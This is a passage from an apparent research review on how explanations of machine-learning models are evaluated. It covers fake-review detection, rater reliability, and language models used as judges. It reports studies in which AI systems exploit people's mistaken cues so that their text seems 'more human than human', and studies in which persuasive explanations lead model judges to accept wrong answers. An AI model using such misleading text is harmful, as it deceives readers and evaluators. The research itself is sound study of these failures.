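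*AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites an earlier experiment as evidence that ophthalmologists can't tell a patient's sex from the retina above chance. Dieck and colleagues also tested ophthalmologists, but first tried to teach them what the network had found. They covered one small part of a photograph at a time with a grey square and recorded how much the network's output changed. In about 80 per cent of 120 photographs, the output changed strongly when the square was near the optic disc, where the nerve and blood vessels enter the eye. They then inspected hundreds of photographs and found that the angles between certain vessels differed between men and women.

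They turned this finding into an online quiz with a tutorial, 50 practice images with feedback and 50 test images without it. The 210 people who finished averaged 54 per cent on the test, which is better than chance but far below the network. The ophthalmologists did no better than anyone else. The best participants got around 70 per cent, but that isn't good evidence of talent, because if 210 people guessed on 50 images, we would expect the top score to be about the same.

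The quiz is a rare test of explanations on a task of this kind, but the score may be low because the vessel angles are a weak cue, because people misjudge them by eye, or because the network depends mostly on something else. Misjudgement by eye is probably part of the problem. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes a simple statistical model that used measured features, including the positions of vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour around it. The model reached an area under the curve of 0.779, so these features help predict sex when researchers measure them precisely and combine them. They still don't account for the performance of the best networks.

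Later work hasn't settled which features the networks use. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues described one network in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021). *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that this network depended noticeably on the fovea, the centre of sharp vision, while another group's network depended on the optic disc. Networks trained on different images may use different features, so the two findings needn't conflict. But *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still describes the responsible features as elusive, even with heat maps.

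Researchers can rule out some explanations without asking anyone to judge them. Dieck and colleagues thought their network might be detecting a pattern that arises in women because each cell switches off one of its two X chromosomes. They tested the network on 36 photographs of people with Turner syndrome, who are female but have only one X chromosome and so shouldn't show the pattern. They rejected this explanation because the network classified 33 of the 36 as female.

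Researchers can also hide a task's answer by not showing the judges a text that contains it, a method described in a later section. In both cases, the researchers can score the judges because they have information that the judges lack.

### Whether a defendant will be arrested again

When a court decides whether to release a defendant, nobody knows whether that person will be arrested again. Researchers can score predictions on past cases with recorded outcomes, but these outcomes are incomplete because the police don't catch every offender and nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Lay people still predict rearrest clearly better than chance.

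The effect of this difference can be seen in a procedure that Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested on ten sets of human decisions, including rearrest predictions and Lai and Tan's hotel reviews. A person and a model judge each case separately, and a second person decides if they disagree. If each person is right with probability *p*, the model with probability *q*, and they make their mistakes independently, the procedure is right with probability

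*pq* + [*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*]*p*.

If the people and the model are each right 65 per cent of the time, their combined accuracy is about 72 per cent, which is better than either alone. If the people are right 51 per cent of the time and the model 87 per cent, their combined accuracy is about 70 per cent, roughly 17 percentage points lower than the model's alone.

In all ten sets, the procedure was more accurate than showing people the model's advice and letting them decide. Four of the sets also included advice with explanations, which did better than the procedure in only three of 16 comparisons. All three involved the hotel reviews, where the second person's decision was little better than chance. None of these four sets was about rearrest, so Berger and colleagues provide no evidence on whether explanations help people predict it.

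### When nobody can supply the answer

A bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan. A forecast for 2060 can be checked eventually, but too late for anyone testing the explanation today. Reviews on a live website can have the same problem, because the people evaluating a detector usually can't find out whether the reviewer stayed at the hotel.

Without correct answers, researchers can't measure whether people do better than chance. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni could rule out lay raters for hotel reviews only because those reviews had known labels. Without labels, raters could be confident and agree with one another while sharing the same mistaken idea of what a fake looks like, and researchers couldn't detect this from the ratings.

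Experiments on assisted decisions lose their main measure for the same reason. Suppose that explanations raise the share of cases in which people follow the model from 60 to 80 per cent. People may be accepting more good advice, more bad advice or both, and researchers cannot tell which without the correct answers. Teaching experiments can still test whether learners come to give the same answers as the model, as was done with chess grandmasters in an experiment described in a later section. But on a task without known answers, this test cannot distinguish a learner who has copied the model's mistakes from one who has learned something true.

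Researchers can use a similar task with known answers and assume that the results carry over, but they can't check that assumption without labels for the task they care about. Mukherjee and colleagues could tell that classifiers trained on crowdworkers' fake reviews failed on Yelp only because they accepted the labels from Yelp's filter as correct.

Designs in which people predict or change the model's output don't need these labels, because people's answers are checked against that output. Experimenters can also plant a feature in the training data, so that they know what the model relies on, and then check whether the explanation reveals that feature.

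## What near-chance judgements can and cannot show

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's argument for leaving the hotel reviews out of their rating test has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To rate a feature as evidence of deception, a person has to know how it relates to deceptive and genuine reviews.
2. People who label reviews at chance show no such knowledge.
3. Their ratings therefore don't measure whether an explanation is correct.

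"Correct" here means that the explanation cites good evidence, not that it is faithful. Even an expert on fake reviews couldn't judge faithfulness, because reading an explanation doesn't reveal what happened inside the model.

### Rating evidence without knowing the task

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, give a formal argument that rating evidence takes knowledge of the task. They distinguish three things a person might understand: which label is right, which label the model will give, and where the two differ. Explanations are computed from the model alone, and the model's prediction is already its best guess at the right label. So an explanation gives someone who has seen the review and the prediction no further information about which label is right. Chen and colleagues conclude that an explanation helps people recognise errors only if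 they add knowledge of their own.

Their example is an alien who understands no human language and has to sort texts by topic. The alien learns from a highlight on "basketball" that the model connects this string of letters with sport, so the alien gets better at predicting the model. But the alien can't tell whether the connection makes sense, and its best policy is to accept every prediction. A confidence score would show the alien which predictions are riskier, but the best policy would stay the same, because an accurate score above 50 per cent is never a reason to reverse a prediction.

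Chen and colleagues describe two kinds of intuition that lay readers can use to spot a model's errors. People may know that a feature is irrelevant, or they may know whether it should raise or lower the prediction, for example that education should lower the predicted risk of reoffending. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) adds that the intuition has to be correct.

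That condition is hard to meet with hotel reviews, as Chen and colleagues' use of "Chicago" illustrates. They first cite it as a word that people know to be irrelevant, so that a model relying on it is more likely to be wrong. They then cite it as a real pattern that people could learn from the model. Either description is defensible, depending on whether the reviews come from the Ott collection, but a lay reader who sees the word highlighted cannot tell which applies.

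### Checking an answer without being able to find it

The main objection is that people can often check an answer they couldn't have found. Few people can quickly find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 89 × 97 gives that product. If raters can check explanations in the same way, it may not matter that they can't label the reviews.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the prediction. In one of its examples, an AI system answers whether a maze has a route to the exit, and highlights the route. Searching the whole maze takes a long time, but anyone can follow the highlighted route and check whether it crosses a wall. Similarly, if a system answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and quotes a sentence from a trusted source,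 a reader who didn't know where he was born can confirm the answer.

Checking has limits even in the maze. A highlighted route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that no other route exists. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a route to one of them is little help, and Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest route to each. Checking a route takes less knowledge than finding one, but the reader still has to know what counts as a valid route. Fok and Weld draw on psychological research about groups, in which members who can't solve a problem must still know enough to recognise the solution.

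A highlighted word in a hotel review doesn't give the reader any reasoning to follow. The reader can see that "Chicago" occurs, but can't tell from a single review that the word is more common in fakes. Checking that would take many labelled reviews or prior knowledge of how fakes differ, which most readers lack. Fok and Weld show that highlights are inconclusive even for film reviews. In their example, the highlighted phrases are full of praise, but the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. A reader can find that mistake by reading the rest of the review, but this means solving the task without the explanation, which most people can't do for hotel reviews.

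Sometimes a highlight reveals an obvious fault, such as a lung cancer detector relying on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this rarely helps, because models often make mistakes for credible reasons and sometimes give the right answer for a bad one. A rater who rejected every prediction based on the word "Chicago" because it looked like an obvious fault would reject many correct ones.

Fok and Weld support their theory with a table of 29 published results. In all five cases where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, including two on hotel reviews, the combination did not do better. In the remaining three it did, but the prediction and a confidence score produced the same benefit without the explanation. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results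 were known. The five tasks, such as mazes and trivia questions, also differ from the rest in other ways.

Lay people could check an explanation of a fake review if it made a factual claim they could look up, such as that the reviewer praises a rooftop pool at a hotel that has none. Their poor labelling would then be no reason to distrust their verdict on the explanation. Chen and colleagues suggest reporting how often the model is right when it relies on a particular word. This would give raters useful information, but they would be trusting the figure instead of judging the evidence. Despite the objection, the argument therefore still holds for explanations that only present a word or pattern as evidence, as AXPLR's patterns and most highlights do.

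### What low accuracy says about knowledge of cues

People who label at chance may still know something about the evidence. Psychologists often analyse such judgements with the lens model, which *The Brunswik Lens Model* applies to deception. In this model, each cue has a validity, which is its correlation with the truth, and a utilisation, which is how strongly it influences the judge. In a rating test, people judge the validity of one cue, but their labelling accuracy depends on all the cues together and how they use them.

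A reader could know one very reliable cue and still score near chance. Suppose a cue appears in 10 per cent of reviews and gives the right answer in 95 per cent of those. A reader who recognises it and guesses on the remaining reviews will get 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 50 = 54.5 per cent right, about the same as real lay readers. A researcher could look for this knowledge by scoring people separately on the reviews that contain the cue. But this reader could judge only that one cue, and a typical explanation lists around ten.

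Low accuracy may also come from the statements rather than the judges. *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection* argues that people detect lies badly mainly because cues vary with the person, the situation and the message, so liars give no reliable signal. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* puts the theoretical maximum accuracy at 70 per cent, even for someone who combines the known cues. It also describes a simulation which found that a slight bias towards publishing positive results could produce the same evidence for cues even if people couldn't use any of them to spot a lie.

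If the texts contain only a weak signal of deception, even a judge who knew everything about the cues would score poorly, so a poor score would be little evidence of what the judge knows. A weak signal can't explain the students' scores on the Ott collection, where programs that count words reach almost 90 per cent accuracy. It is a more plausible cause when the texts differ only in honesty. Soldner and colleagues' classifier labelled just 60.3 per cent of positive phone reviews correctly under that condition, so a reader with 55 per cent accuracy would be about halfway between guessing and the classifier. Texts with a weak signal don't help a researcher test explanations, though, because they contain little real evidence for an explanation to cite.

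Other research attributes more of the poor performance to the judges. Zheng, Rozenkrantz and Sharot (2024), in *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues*, link it to judges relying too little on statistical cues and too much on their own behaviour. According to *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people can reach around 70 per cent accuracy if they use a structured interview, a scoring system or a simple rule, such as judging only how detailed a statement is. People can evidently see how detailed a statement is, but they don't use this well unless prompted. A researcher could therefore ask raters whether a passage is detailed and use labelled data to test whether detail indicates honesty.

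Hiring professionals is unlikely to solve the problem. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* cites average accuracy between 53 and 55 per cent for both novices and people with relevant experience, such as police officers, judges and psychiatrists. A researcher who wants skilled raters would have to select them by testing candidates on labelled reviews.

### Separating bias from inability

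Truth bias can also make accuracy understate what people know. Signal detection theory separates such bias from the ability to tell the two classes apart. It assumes that each review gives the reader an impression of how fake it is, and that the reader answers "fake" when the impression passes some threshold. If the impressions from genuine and fake reviews follow two bell curves of equal width, the distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is

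*d′* = *z*(share of fakes caught) − *z*(share of genuine reviews called fake).

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A stricter threshold lowers both shares but leaves *d′* unchanged. A reader whose threshold is midway between the curves has no bias and is right with probability Φ(*d′*/2), where Φ converts positions back into proportions.

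The first of Ott and colleagues' three student judges caught 29 of 80 fakes (*z* = −0.35) and called 10 of 80 genuine reviews fake (*z* = −1.15). This gives a *d′* of 0.80, and Φ(0.40) is about 66 per cent. The same calculation for all three gives:

| Judge | *d′* | Measured accuracy | Accuracy without bias | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First student | 0.80 | 61.9% | 66% | 57–73% |
| Second student | 0.76 | 56.9% | 65% | 54–75% |
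| Third student | 0.17 | 53.1% | 53% | 45–61% |

Ott and colleagues published the shares but not these estimates. The estimates have a wide margin of error because each student judged only 80 reviews per class. They may also be too high, because accuracy stayed about the same when Ott and colleagues reduced the bias by telling judges the proportion of fakes.

The second student's result changes most. The accuracy alone could have been luck, but 15 of the 19 reviews this student called fake were fake. Picking 19 reviews at random would give a split that uneven less than 2% of the time, so the student probably had some real ability that the bias concealed. All three students still scored far below the best classifier, whose *d′* was about 2.5.

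Bias doesn't always explain near-chance accuracy. The people who worked alone in Kleinberg and Verschuere's experiment caught 24 per cent of the lies, but also called 22 per cent of the truthful statements lies. Their pooled *d′* is about 0.07, so they would have scored about 51 per cent even without bias.

The distinction also matters for ratings of explanations. If a rater is reluctant to call anything a sign of deception and scores every word one point too low, the researcher can add the point back, and correlations are unaffected even without this correction. No such adjustment can fix the ratings of someone who can't tell good signs from bad ones.

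### Information and voting

When half of the reviews are fake, finding out whether a particular one is fake provides one bit of information. A judge who is right with probability *p*, and equally accurate on both classes, provides 1 − *H*(*p*) bits per answer, where

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

One answer from a judge who is right 55 per cent of the time provides about 0.007 bits of information, and one from a judge who is right 90 per cent of the time provides 0.53 bits, more than 70 times as much. Close to 50 per cent, the information shrinks with the square of the distance from chance, so a judge who is right 52.5 per cent of the time provides a quarter as much as one who is right 55 per cent of the time.

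Researchers can try to compensate for near-chance accuracy by collecting more answers per item. If each judge is right 55 per cent of the time and judges make their mistakes independently, the majority answer of five judges, the number who rated each item in the AXPLR test, is right about 59 per cent of the time. Reaching 90 per cent takes about 163 judges.

Majority voting lowers accuracy if each judge is right less than half the time. At 45 per cent accuracy, a majority of 163 judges is right only 10 per cent of the time. Truth bias creates this problem for fake reviews even when overall accuracy is above 50 per cent. Each of the three students caught fewer than half of the fakes. If they voted independently, the rates at which they answered "fake" for each class should produce a majority accuracy of 58 per cent, which is what Ott and colleagues found. Adding a hundred similar judges would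 push the majority towards calling every review genuine, and accuracy towards 50 per cent.

A lower threshold would avoid this. On average, the students judged 30 per cent of the fake reviews and 16 per cent of the genuine ones to be fake. With enough independent judges, a researcher could classify a review as fake whenever more than about 23 per cent of them judged it fake.

Judges' mistakes are rarely independent, because people tend to find the same reviews convincing. This limits how much a majority vote can improve on judges who are each right 55 per cent of the time. If they all judge the same reviews correctly, the majority is also right 55 per cent of the time, however many people vote. If the correlation between any two judges' mistakes is just 0.1, the majority's accuracy still levels off at roughly 62 per cent as more people vote.

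### Noisy ratings and shared stereotypes

Random disagreement among raters lowers the correlation between their ratings and an explanation method's scores, which was the measure in the AXPLR test. The standard formula is:

*observed r* = *true r* × √(*reliability of the ratings* × *reliability of the explanation scores*).

Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that is not random error. The second reliability is 1 if the explanation method always returns the same numbers for the same input. Averaging *k* raters, each with reliability ρ, raises the reliability of the ratings to *k*ρ/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ). With five raters and a true correlation of 0.60, the results are:

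| Reliability of one rater | Reliability of the average of five | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

The same explanation method can therefore look good on one task and poor on another simply because raters disagree more on the second. The next section covers how much raters agreed, but published kappas are unsuitable for this formula. In the AXPLR test, kappa for the spam patterns was 0.001, which would limit the observed correlation to about 0.07, yet one version of the method reached 0.69. This is probably partly because this kind of kappa counts "spam" and "definitely spam" as complete disagreement.

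When methods are compared on the same ratings, noise shrinks every method's correlation by the same factor. The better method therefore still tends to have the higher correlation, and more raters make the difference clearer.

More raters don't help if they all hold the same false belief. Suppose every rater thinks that gushing praise indicates a fake and that naming the city indicates a real guest. In this invented example, positive numbers point towards "deceptive". The faithful explanation reports the model's real weights, while the false one reports weights the model doesn't have:

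| Word | Raters' average | Faithful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | −1 | +1.2 | 0 |
| my | 0 | +0.7 | 0 |
| fantastic | +2 | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| beautiful | +2 | 0 | +0.9 |
| location | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| bathroom | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The raters agree perfectly, so the reliability is 1. Their ratings correlate at 0.95 with the false explanation and −0.17 with the faithful one. If the reliability were 0.25, the expected correlations would be 0.47 and −0.08. Better agreement therefore widens the false explanation's lead and makes it more convincing.

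Real readers do share false beliefs of this kind. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022) reports that people took family words and first-person pronouns as signs that a person had written a self-description, although these were equally common in AI-generated ones. In experiments, AI systems could exploit such beliefs to produce text that readers found "more human than human". Participants were judging who wrote the text, not whether it was honest, but the same belief would mislead readers of the Ott collection, where "my" and "husband" are signs of a fake. Ott and colleagues cite a similar result for online dating, where people failed to detect deceptive profiles because they relied on unrelated cues, such as second-person pronouns.

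### What the ratings still measure

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive explanations, which are as faithful to the model as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some faithfulness to suit the user. If users have a mistaken idea of the task, explanations can score well in tests with people by matching the mistake. Herman expects the problem to grow, because journals tend to publish the methods that score best and other researchers then copy them. The paper reports no experiments. As a remedy, it proposes that researchers first build the most faithful explanation they can and check it with a formula, and only then adapt it for users and test the adaptation with people.

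People who label at chance can take part in that second step because it concerns their reactions, such as whether an explanation persuades them. In *HIVE* (2021), a framework for testing explanations of image classifiers, participants found 60 per cent of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing. A researcher who wants to learn how often explanations would mislead the public needs participants who are no better at the task than the public is.

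Lay people can also judge whether an explanation is clear. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni thought their patterns might be hard to understand, so they translated them into plain language for the workers and, in another version of the question, showed matching phrases. A researcher could ask people to restate what each version claims. The researcher could use hotel reviews as easily as clothing reviews, because people don't need to know which reviews are fake to do this.

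Ratings also show what people expect. A developer can tell from a low score for "Chicago" that the highlight will surprise users and may need further explanation. Such expectations affect behaviour. Chen and colleagues found that participants agreed with a prediction more often if its explanation matched their intuitions.

Similarly, *HIVE* found that participants preferred a model with explanations to one without. This is valid evidence of their preference, but it doesn't show whether the model deserved their trust.

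These measurements apply only to people who resemble the raters. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) warns that different groups of users may not agree on the evidence in complicated tasks, and that researchers use human annotation mostly for uncontentious tasks, such as detecting objects in images. Explanations that convince paid online workers may not convince the moderators who remove fake reviews for a travel site, so a developer building a tool for those moderators would need ratings from them.

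## Asking people to rate explanations or mark evidence

Researchers collect people's judgements of explanations in two main ways. They show people an explanation and ask them to rate it, or they ask people to mark the words they regard as evidence and measure how much a model's highlights overlap with those marks. Both methods measure plausibility, since both use people's idea of good evidence as the standard.

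### Rating evidence from clothing reviews and phone messages

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used ratings to test whether AXPLR's adjusted scores agree with human judgement better than the classifier's plain weights do. They took 500 test examples each from the clothing reviews and the phone messages. The classifier was more than 90 per cent confident about all of these, so ambiguous texts wouldn't count against the explanations. Without seeing the full text, workers saw one piece of evidence at a time, as a pattern translated into plain language, up to five sample phrases that match the pattern, or the phrase that matched it in the text being explained.

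Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni paid the workers one to three cents per question and scored each answer from 2 (definitely positive or definitely spam) to −2 (the opposite). They averaged the five answers to each question and calculated the Pearson correlation between these averages and the explanation's scores. The correlation is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relation.

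They tested several versions of AXPLR. The version in this table puts the most general patterns first:

| | Clothing: patterns | Clothing: samples | Clothing: phrases | Spam: patterns | Spam: samples | Spam: phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weights, all patterns | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| General patterns, before adjustment | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.53 | −0.02 |
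| General patterns, after adjustment | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| Agreement among workers (kappa) | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.001 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

On the clothing reviews, the adjusted scores beat the plain weights for all three kinds of question. This is good evidence that AXPLR's explanations are more plausible, but not that they are more faithful, because the plain weights are exactly what the classifier adds up.

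The spam results are erratic. Across all versions, 17 of the 21 correlations lie between −0.05 and 0.31, and the highest, 0.69, comes from the questions on which the workers agreed least. Adjusting the scores lowered that correlation to 0.52 but raised the corresponding one for clothing reviews. A researcher with only the spam ratings might have concluded that AXPLR's adjustment makes explanations less plausible. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni considered the spam ratings less reliable and based their conclusions on the clothing reviews.

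People are good at spotting spam, so the poor agreement can't be because they are unable to do the task. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni attribute it to the missing context. "Worthless" indicates a negative review wherever it appears, but "call" also occurs in messages between friends. Someone reading a whole message can see that a stranger is offering a prize, but rating the word "call" alone takes a different skill, estimating how much more often it occurs in spam.

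People therefore need to be able to do the task to give this kind of rating, but that ability isn't enough. Showing workers the whole message might help with spam, although those who had already decided it was spam might then rate every word as a sign of spam. It would help less with hotel reviews, where "my" and "Chicago" are just as uninformative on their own, because most readers can't tell a fake even when they see the whole review.

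### Comparing highlights with the words people mark

Some datasets come with marked evidence. In HateExplain, a collection of texts for hate speech detection, annotators highlighted the part of each text that could justify their decision. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), researchers can use these highlights as ground truth for explanations. ERASER, a benchmark from 2020, made such comparisons standard by collecting datasets with marked evidence and scoring models' highlights against it. One score counts shared words, and another treats a highlighted passage as a match if it overlaps enough with a marked one.

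The invented review from earlier, "My husband loved Chicago. Small bathroom, great location", shows how the word score works. Suppose a model highlights "my", "husband" and "Chicago", and a reader marks "husband", "loved" and "great". One of the three highlighted words is marked (a precision of 1/3), and one of the three marked words is highlighted (a recall of 1/3). The score, called F1, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is also 1/3. If the reader had marked only "loved" and "great", the model's highlights would score 0 even if they matched its weights exactly, while a false explanation that highlighted only those two words would score 1.

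Overlap is often incomplete even on tasks that people find easy. *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* (Majumder, Camburu and colleagues, 2022) introduced RExC, a system that gives highlights and a written reason with each answer. On the word score, scaled to 100, its highlights reached 73.5 for deciding whether one sentence follows from another and 56.1 for common-sense questions, both higher than the best earlier systems.

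Researchers can also score a written reason by its similarity to one that a person wrote. But a question can have many good explanations, and a reference usually contains only one, so people may prefer reasons that don't match it. Majumder and colleagues built a version of RExC without training it on human-written reasons. On the common-sense questions, its reasons scored lower for similarity than those of an earlier system, WT5 (38.1 against 52.0), but raters scored them higher (83.4 out of 100 against 73.0). Raters also scored the full version of RExC slightly above the human-written reasons (87.4 against 84.8).

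With hotel reviews, the marks would be unreliable. If annotators mark the words that justify their own decisions, and 45 per cent of those decisions are wrong, nearly half of the marks will support the wrong label. Discarding those marks would still leave many that justify lucky guesses. An annotator who can tell whether a review is deceptive in 10 per cent of cases and guesses on the rest will be right 55 per cent of the time, but 45 of every 55 correct decisions will be guesses.

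Telling annotators the correct label first would prevent wrong decisions, but they still wouldn't know why the label was correct. They would look for something that fitted it, and Tan observed that people readily explain even wrong labels.

### Screening raters for ability

Majumder and colleagues made sure annotators could solve the task before they rated RExC's written reasons. Two annotators then judged whether each reason justified the answer, choosing from "yes", "weak yes", "weak no" and "no". Their agreement (kappa) was between 0.72 and 0.81 on the five tasks, at least twice the highest value in the AXPLR test. Screening may not be the main cause of the higher agreement, because the annotators also saw the whole input, the answer and a written reason instead of an isolated phrase.

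The annotators rated only reasons for correct answers. This keeps the model's mistakes from lowering the ratings, but we can't tell whether its reasons would have persuaded people to accept wrong answers.

Screening works on these tasks because most people can pass, but hardly anyone may be able to pass a test on hotel reviews. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni had 100 people judge ten hotel reviews each before a tutorial. The standard deviation of the scores was between 1.36 and 1.60 correct answers in the four groups, and guessing would give 1.58. The scores should have varied more if many of the participants had been skilled at the task.

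A short screening test would mostly select lucky people. Suppose that ten of 1,000 candidates can label 90 per cent of hotel reviews correctly and the rest are right 55 per cent of the time. If the test has ten reviews and the pass mark is eight, about nine skilled candidates will pass, along with about 99 of the others. If the test has 40 reviews and the pass mark is 32, about ten skilled candidates and one other will pass, but the researcher has to pay for 40,000 judgements to find them. If none of the candidates are skilled, about one person will still pass the longer test by luck.

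Even skilled raters might not be ideal. Raters who pass a test on the Ott collection know the cues that predict its labels, but some of these cues probably reflect where the reviews came from rather than whether they are honest. These raters might approve of "Chicago" as evidence because they have learned the same quirk of the data as the classifier.

### Twelve students and a fake review detector

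Researchers have asked people to judge explanations of fake reviews anyway. Shajalal and colleagues had their 12 master's students score the three fake reviews, then showed them highlighted words and let them change their scores. The students didn't know that all three were fake. The highlights came from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that works backwards through a neural network and divides its output score among the input words.

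The students changed 12 of their 36 scores, five towards "fake" and seven towards "genuine". The average fell only from 2.36 to 2.33 stars. Since every review was fake, helpful explanations should have lowered it much more.

In the discussion afterwards, Shajalal and colleagues asked the students whether the highlights were meaningful and helped them decide. One student gave the highlights "two out of 10" and another "two or three", but the researchers didn't collect approval scores systematically. The student who said "two out of 10" introduced the answer with "as my colleague just said", so the students had probably heard one another's opinions. Several objected that individual words mattered less than the structure or tone of the whole review.

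One student found the highlights convincing and lowered the third review's score from five stars to two after seeing "excellent", "amazing" and "great" marked in it. Another student thought that adjectives made a review more realistic. The first student was right about this review, but in a test without genuine reviews, anything that makes people more suspicious will look like an improvement. Meng and colleagues' participants also distrusted praise, which led them to reject genuine reviews.

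The low approval is hard to interpret. Shajalal and colleagues attribute it to fake and genuine reviews using similar words of praise, whereas individual words are better clues in sentiment analysis or hate speech detection. But their detectors labelled about 96 per cent of the reviews correctly, so the texts must differ in some way. The highlights may not have shown what the detectors used, or they may have been accurate but in a form the students couldn't interpret. Asking more students wouldn't show which, because none of them could see how the detectors worked. High approval would have been hard to interpret too, since even randomly chosen highlights can raise people's trust in a model.

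### Experts

Experts are an obvious replacement for lay raters if they can do the task. In fact-checking, for example, journalists at the website PolitiFact publish a long account of the evidence about a claim and a short justification of their verdict. *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the short justifications as the standard for a system that picks four sentences from the long account.

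Atanasova and colleagues trained one system only to imitate experts' justifications, and a second to predict the verdict as well. On a measure of shared word pairs, the first scored 13.5 and the second 12.9, while taking the first four sentences scored 7.0. In a manual evaluation, however, people judged the second system's explanations more informative and better overall. The two systems' scores are close, but the results suggest that copying an expert's explanation closely isn't always the best aim, even when the expert is reliable.

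Police officers and judges detect lies about as badly as everyone else, so professional experience isn't enough for deception. The most promising experts are people like the five frequent users of language models in Russell and colleagues' experiment, who recognised AI-written articles almost perfectly. They could probably say whether a highlighted phrase is a real sign of AI writing but, like any other rater, they couldn't tell whether a detector had relied on it.

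### Language models as raters

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) describes language models as a practical substitute for costly studies with people, and cites earlier work in which strong models agreed closely with human preferences. Such agreement is useful when people are right, but on hotel reviews a model that agreed with lay raters would repeat their mistakes. The language models that Meng and colleagues tested also did no better than people at recognising fake reviews, so a screening test would have excluded them as well.

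Language models can also accept a wrong answer because it comes with a plausible explanation. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models questions about images, such as charts and medical scans, each with a proposed answer. The models judged whether the answer was correct without seeing a reference answer. For each of 180 questions, the researchers kept the image and the answer the same and changed the accompanying text.

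| Text accompanying the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning generated with the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

With an explanation, the models accepted more correct and more incorrect answers. In signal detection terms, their threshold for accepting an answer fell, but their ability to tell right from wrong (*d′*) didn't clearly change. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would hardly have noticed the shift.

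Generic explanations with no relevant content made the models slightly stricter, and explanations taken from other questions made them much stricter, so extra text alone wasn't the cause. The models evidently responded to whether the text supported the answer, but gave that support too much weight. On average, adding persuasive techniques to a plain justification had no further effect.

Cai and colleagues also tried having the models solve the question first, which is similar to screening human raters for ability. This gave limited or inconsistent protection, and persuasive explanations caused errors even on easy questions that the models answered correctly on their own. The effect averaged about 20 points in the eight open models, but two of the six commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation.

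*C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested whether models can judge the reasoning behind an answer, using 450 mathematical solutions in which people had approved every step. Mittal and Arike replaced one step in each solution with a plausible but illogical one. When three models had to judge that step, they detected the fault in 83 to 95 per cent of cases, and wrongly objected to 10 to 30 per cent of the original steps. The three models did worse with whole solutions, reporting an error in about 90 per cent of the altered ones but also in 40 to 55 per cent of the flawless ones.

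The models were also poor at detecting omissions. When Mittal and Arike deleted 70 per cent of the steps from the middle part of the solutions, the models still rated the solutions about 3 out of 4 for completeness. The three models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. An explanation that leaves out the decisive step can still read well, which makes such omissions a serious problem for anyone testing explanations.

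Mittal and Arike use "faithfulness" to mean that the reasoning is valid and complete, but a valid argument may have played no part in producing the model's answer. The judge's instructions in *Play Favorites* (2025) define a faithful answer as one that agrees with the text supplied. The judge in *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) scores how well an explanation matches the model's behaviour, but it can award up to four of the ten points for "a plausible internal reason for the model's output". In two published examples, this judge's scores were 9.55 and 6.90, close to the human scores of 10.0 and 7.24. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy if neither the judge nor the people knew what the model had used.

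None of these results shows that a language model can recognise a faithful explanation by reading it. There is reason to doubt that it could, because a rater given only the input, output and explanation has the same information as a human reader. It also needs evidence about the explained model's behaviour, such as the measurements in *Walk the Talk?* (2025), which compares the concepts that most affect a model's answers with the concepts its explanations mention. Automatic measures of faithfulness aren't yet dependable enough to check such raters. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) edited models to create pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations, and all the measures they tested often failed to beat a random baseline.

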